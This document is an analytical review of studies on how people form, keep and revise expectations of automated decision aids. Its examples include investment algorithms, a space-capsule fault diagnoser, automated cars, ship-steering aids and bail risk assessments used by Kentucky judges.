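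In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) came closer to giving people the same experience with both kinds of adviser. Online participants played four investment games, two with a human fund manager and two with an algorithm. In each of 24 rounds, they forecast the fund's return, decided whether to invest and saw the result. The researchers matched each human manager with an algorithm that had almost identical returns and the same run of good or bad results at about the same time.

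On average, participants forecast nearly the same returns from the humans and the algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to lower expectations more after a machine's bad results than after a human's. However, the average includes rounds before any losses, and opposite reactions among participants could have cancelled out. A fund can also lose money because the market falls, so participants may have blamed the manager less for a poor return than they would blame a detector for missing a soldier.

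Participants also differed in the return they had to expect before investing. Some needed to expect a higher return from an algorithm than from a human, and others the reverse. These differences were unrelated to differences in their forecasts, so someone could expect equal returns from both managers and still invest less often with the algorithm. Errors might also affect this threshold. A person who has seen a machine fail could keep the same estimate of its accuracy but want a bigger advantage before following it again. A study that measured only forecasts would miss this change.

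## Why the first expectation lasts or fades

The Beta model and the delta rule both assume that people find out whether each of the aid's answers was right. At work they often don't, and someone who accepts advice without checking it will see few of the aid's errors. Suppose an aid advises on 50 cases and gets five wrong. A user who checks ten of the cases at random will see one error on average, and has about a 31% chance of seeing none.

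On average, nine of the ten answers she checks will be correct, so those answers alone give her a small but fair sample. She will overestimate the aid's accuracy if she also counts the other 40 answers as correct because nothing seemed to go wrong, since she would then credit it with 49 correct answers out of 50.

The table shows what she would believe after 50 cases if she began with the 1999 students' average forecast of 93% and a belief strength of 10.

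| How she learns | Aid is right on 90% | Aid is right on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every case | 90.5% | 73.8% |
| Checks one in five and ignores the rest | 91.5% | 81.5% |
| Checks one in five and counts the rest as correct | 97.2% | 93.8% |

Even if she learns in the worst way, she ends up only about 7 points too optimistic about the better aid. Her expectation of the 70% aid barely changes when she learns this way, although the aid has made 15 errors.

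Random checking can leave an inflated expectation in place, but people seldom check at random, and selective checking can just as easily make an accurate expectation too low. If she checks the ten answers that look odd, she might catch four of the better aid's five errors. Judging by those ten, she would put its accuracy at 60%, when it is actually 90%.

People who aren't told the right answers have to judge the aid by their own. In the earlier example, the student was right on 80% of slides and the detector on 90%, and they agreed on 74%. If she trusts her own answers, she will put the detector's accuracy at about 74%. This may be one reason why people often underestimate imperfect aids. She would arrive at 74% whatever she had expected, so this explanation differs from the one in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which is that people hoped for perfection and were disappointed.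 Without feedback, a high expectation lasts mainly in people who don't work out an answer for themselves.

The effort needed to recover from an error may matter too. In an experiment with an AI scheduling assistant, people on average considered a version tuned to avoid false positives less accurate than one tuned to avoid false negatives, even though both had the same overall accuracy. The researchers thought that the effort of recovering from each kind of error probably played a part. If so, a favourable first expectation could last longer for an aid whose mistakes are easy to fix than for an equally accurate one whose mistakes are harder to fix.

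### Early success and the first failure

An aid's success can also reduce how much people check its advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a loop similar to what other researchers call "learned carelessness". Good advice raises trust, and people with more trust check less. As long as the aid keeps working, they have no reason to start checking again. A failure should have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

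They tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause and proposed a repair, which it carried out if the student agreed. Students could first verify the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The aid diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before misdiagnosing the last one. For half of the students, it had also misdiagnosed the first fault.

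The students first rated their trust after training with the aid, so the ratings don't measure what they expected beforehand. In the two-hour sessions with 20 correct diagnoses, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks if the aid had not failed at the start. A single failure at the start reduced trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it.

Such a slow recovery can be reasonable. Under the Beta model, someone who expects 95% accuracy needs 19 correct answers to cancel out one error, however strongly she holds the belief. People with high expectations should therefore take longer to recover from an error, even if they don't overreact to it.

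The students who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its later diagnoses, and they kept this up after their trust had recovered. The others opened 92.0%, and their checking did not clearly decline even as their trust increased with the aid's continued success.

The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end also fits only half of the theory:

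| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First failure they had seen | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Second failure they had seen | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An earlier failure clearly protected students from following the wrong diagnosis. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer followed it after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, though the difference could easily be chance. If success made people careless, the opposite should have happened. Manzey and colleagues also note that such effects usually develop over months or years at work, which a two-hour session can only imitate.

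Checking doesn't guarantee that people will notice an error. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed, and 4 of those could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. A high expectation can apparently last even when the evidence against it is on the screen. All five students would have seemed careful if judged only by which readings they opened.

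### Expectations that carry over

People who use one system for several tasks also carry their opinion of it from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues had participants use the same AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. They found that each extra 10 points in a participant's rating of the AI after one task went with 3 to 4 extra points before the next. If one person rated the AI at 85 after the picture questions and another rated it at 45 after the grammar task, their ratings would be about 12 to 16 points apart before travel planning, although neither had seen the AI plan a trip.

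Part of this link may come from people who think well of AI whatever the task. The rest looks like carry-over, which Biswas and colleagues regard as a failure to reset. Expecting people to reset between tasks seems too strict. If systems that do well at one task tend to do well at others, a bad record on grammar is some evidence that a system will plan travel badly. How much people should carry over depends on how closely the system's accuracy on one task is related to its accuracy on the next, which a new user has little way of knowing.

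Carry-over also makes it harder to separate a prior expectation from trust earned during use. Someone who asks a familiar chatbot a new kind of question may base her forecast mostly on how well it wrote her emails. A high forecast would then be weak evidence that she expects machines in general to make few errors.

People's opinion of one system can also affect their opinion of others. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and others in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. They also describe an experiment by Manoli and others in which people saw either an AI or a human behave harmfully. Participants extended their distrust to all AI systems more strongly than to humans in general. If the same happens with ordinary mistakes, one bad aid could lower people's expectations of the next, while a bad colleague would mostly harm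 their own reputation. But harmful behaviour gives people reasons for distrust that ordinary mistakes do not, so this is only a lead for premise 4.

### Which wrong expectations correct themselves

The most direct evidence on how long a wrong expectation lasts comes from Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. They gave people an aid that was right 75% of the time, but told each person it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another. The researchers measured expectations before use, and later measured perceived reliability, compliance, reliance and performance.

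Participants initially believed what they had heard. After the first day, the estimates of those who had heard 90% no longer differed detectably from the true 75%. Those who had heard 60% underestimated the aid throughout each experiment, even the one that lasted four days.

People therefore seem to correct inflated expectations more readily than deflated ones. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, errors affected people more than successes did, but that alone does not explain the difference. Suppose someone moves her estimate 2% of the way toward 100% after each correct answer and 4% of the way toward zero after each error. If the aid is right 75% of the time, her estimate will eventually hover around 60%, wherever it started. This would account for the people who had heard 60%, but those who had heard 90% should have ended up near 60% too, and they seem to have stopped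 near 75%.

A general tendency to underrate imperfect aids fits both results better. Suppose both groups had closed half the gap between the figure they heard and the true one, which would put their estimates at 82.5% and 67.5%. If people also rate imperfect aids 7.5 points too low, the groups would report 75% and 60%. The first group would look perfectly calibrated and the second would seem to have learned nothing, although both had learned equally well. If this explanation is right, people who heard the true figure should also end up rating the aid too low.

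Whatever the explanation, the result is encouraging for anyone worried about bias toward automation, because experience apparently tends to correct a favourable expectation, at least when people can see how the aid performs. But the expectation in these experiments came from a number that the researchers supplied. A general belief that machines rarely make mistakes may be harder to change, because someone can treat one disappointing aid as an exception.

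People kept using the aid as the expectation faded. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in use between the groups, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. This fits poorly with premise 3, since expectations that began 30 percentage points apart made little difference to behaviour. Perceived utility might explain this. If participants thought they would do worse than 60% without help while busy with a second task, they had reason to use the aid whichever figure they had heard. The groups may also have differed in the first few trials, with the difference hidden when the researchers combined those trials with later ones.

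Other research has found a similar gap between opinion and use. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changing an aid's reliability affected people's trust in the aid more than twice as strongly as it affected their dependence on it. People who trusted an aid more did not reliably depend on it more.

### Information and practice before use

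Designers can also try to change expectations before people start. Researchers in Germany tried this with an automated car in a driving simulator. In their first experiment, 31 people rated their trust in the car at an average of 4.59 on a seven-point scale before trying it. Among those whose car worked throughout the main drive, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. These drivers' expectations were therefore not very high to begin with.

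For the others, the car malfunctioned halfway through and came to a safe stop at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next stretch of automated driving.

In a second experiment with 47 people, about half learned beforehand that glare from large reflective surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger such a stop, and they practised one. When the car later malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among drivers without this preparation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those with it. The warning did not noticeably reduce initial trust.

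The groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people, so the difference between their falls in trust is uncertain. The preparation also combined an explanation with practice. In the first experiment, everyone had practised with a malfunction without being told the reason for it, and trust still fell when another one occurred. The explanation may therefore have mattered more than the practice, although the people compared were in different experiments.

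Experiencing an aid's failures in training may make people more careful only about the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to use an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while the rest were only told that it might fail. The first group later relied less blindly on the alarms and overlooked fewer problems, but they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one.

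In the space capsule experiment, by contrast, the early failure was a wrong diagnosis, and students who had seen it were less likely to follow another wrong diagnosis. These results suggest that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have seen, without lowering their expectations of the aid as a whole. With only 24 participants, though, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect on how people treated diagnoses.

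*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is a more pessimistic review. It found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Two years later, Manzey and colleagues described direct experience of failures as a possible countermeasure. Both claims can be true if training makes the bias less common but doesn't eliminate it. In the later experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail still followed its second wrong diagnosis.

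### More trust and more accurate trust

Trust in an aid is worth preserving only if that trust is warranted. The informed drivers stayed confident after a malfunction, but whether their confidence was justified depends on how often such malfunctions happen and how safely the car handles them. In the 2003 soldier studies, explaining why the detector might err raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

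A more useful measure is how much more often people follow good advice than bad. If an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points, people have become more compliant but no better at telling when to comply.

In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 psychology students steered a ship to avoid collisions, with help from an aid that recommended turning left or right. The aid was correct on 28 of its 32 recommendations to turn. The students learned that its advice was based on safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation, which favour turning right. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn. Pharmer and colleagues report 66% compliance in an earlier study, where the aid did not use the navigation rules.

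The explanation may not have caused the increase, because the researchers had also changed the algorithm. They attribute the increase to greater compliance with advice to turn left, which students followed 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. But elsewhere in the paper they give the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean that compliance with this advice had not increased. The 48% and 63% figures may come from different sets of trials.

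Compliance with wrong advice fell from 85% in the earlier study to 68%, but this was still close to the 72% compliance with correct advice, so the students barely distinguished between the two. The 68% figure is based on only four wrong recommendations per person.

In a second experiment with 56 students, the researchers showed half of them how confident the aid was in each recommendation:

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
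|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings | 76.2% | 60.6% | 15.6 points |
| Without confidence ratings | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23.2 points |

The aid's confidence ratings did not significantly affect compliance with either kind of advice, and the small differences were in the wrong direction. This may be partly because the ratings were inaccurate. On easy problems, the aid was always right but showed 75% to 80% confidence. On hard ones, it was right about 59% of the time, which is close to guessing, but showed 65% to 69%. Students who took these numbers literally would have trusted the aid too little on easy problems and too much on hard ones.

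*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from confidence ratings, for either decision accuracy or trust, in a task that involved managing uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency did help people use the aid more accurately. The researchers suggest that confidence ratings might be more useful to people who are busy with another task and feel they have less time to verify the advice.

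Pharmer's first experiment also shows why trust ratings are a poor substitute for this comparison. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in compliance. The students rated their trust at the end of the session, so some may just have been describing how often they had followed the aid.

### Use over months and years

Even a four-day experiment is much shorter than the time people usually own a car or work with a diagnostic program. Glikson and Woolley reviewed research on how trust in AI changes over longer periods of interaction and concluded that trust in robots starts low and tends to rise, while trust in virtual assistants and in AI built into other software starts high and commonly falls.

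The pattern for assistants and built-in AI is what we would expect if a favourable first impression faded with experience. The rising trust in robots is harder to reconcile with Barg-Walkow and Rogers, whose participants did not fully give up their low expectations. But many of the studies in the review equated trust with liking a system, being attracted to it or having a good general opinion of AI. People can come to like a robot more, or a chatbot less, without changing how many errors they expect from it.

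Court records cover much longer periods. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, the conditions for a defendant's release before trial. The assessment predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, a study of more than a million criminal cases, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016.

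The records show that the tool's influence on judges declined, but they don't show that judges had expected too much of it and become disillusioned. Judges started using the assessments because the law required it, so their early compliance is no evidence that they expected few errors. The Intercept also reports that nobody supervised how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. A judge who had doubted the tool from the start could have gone along with it while the law was new and stopped once she realised that nobody was checking.

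Judges might still have lost faith in the tool, because they see its errors selectively. Suppose the tool correctly predicts that 10% of the defendants it rates as low risk will miss court. A judge who releases 200 of them will see 20 fail to appear, and may count each one as a mistake by the tool. If she detains someone rated as high risk, she never learns whether he would have come back. She could come to doubt the low ratings but not the high ones. Failures to appear and crimes before trial increased after the law, so judges had more such cases to notice.

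Judges' use of a tool can also change while its accuracy stays the same. Another analysis of bail decisions in Kentucky, covering 2011 to 2013, used a period when the recommendations attached to the predictions changed but the predictions did not. The new recommendations affected judges' decisions. Judges' opinions of the tool's forecasts can't easily explain this, since the forecasts were the same as before.

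Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, suggests another motive. He interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to deal with competing pressures. A score can make a decision look more legitimate, so a judge might cite a low one to defend an unpopular release even if she didn't think it was more accurate than her own judgement. She could then ignore the next score if it didn't support the decision she wanted.

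Even the overrides in Kentucky don't point to a general loss of confidence. The Intercept describes a 2019 study that found judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. One researcher said judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants but treated it as a warning for Black defendants.
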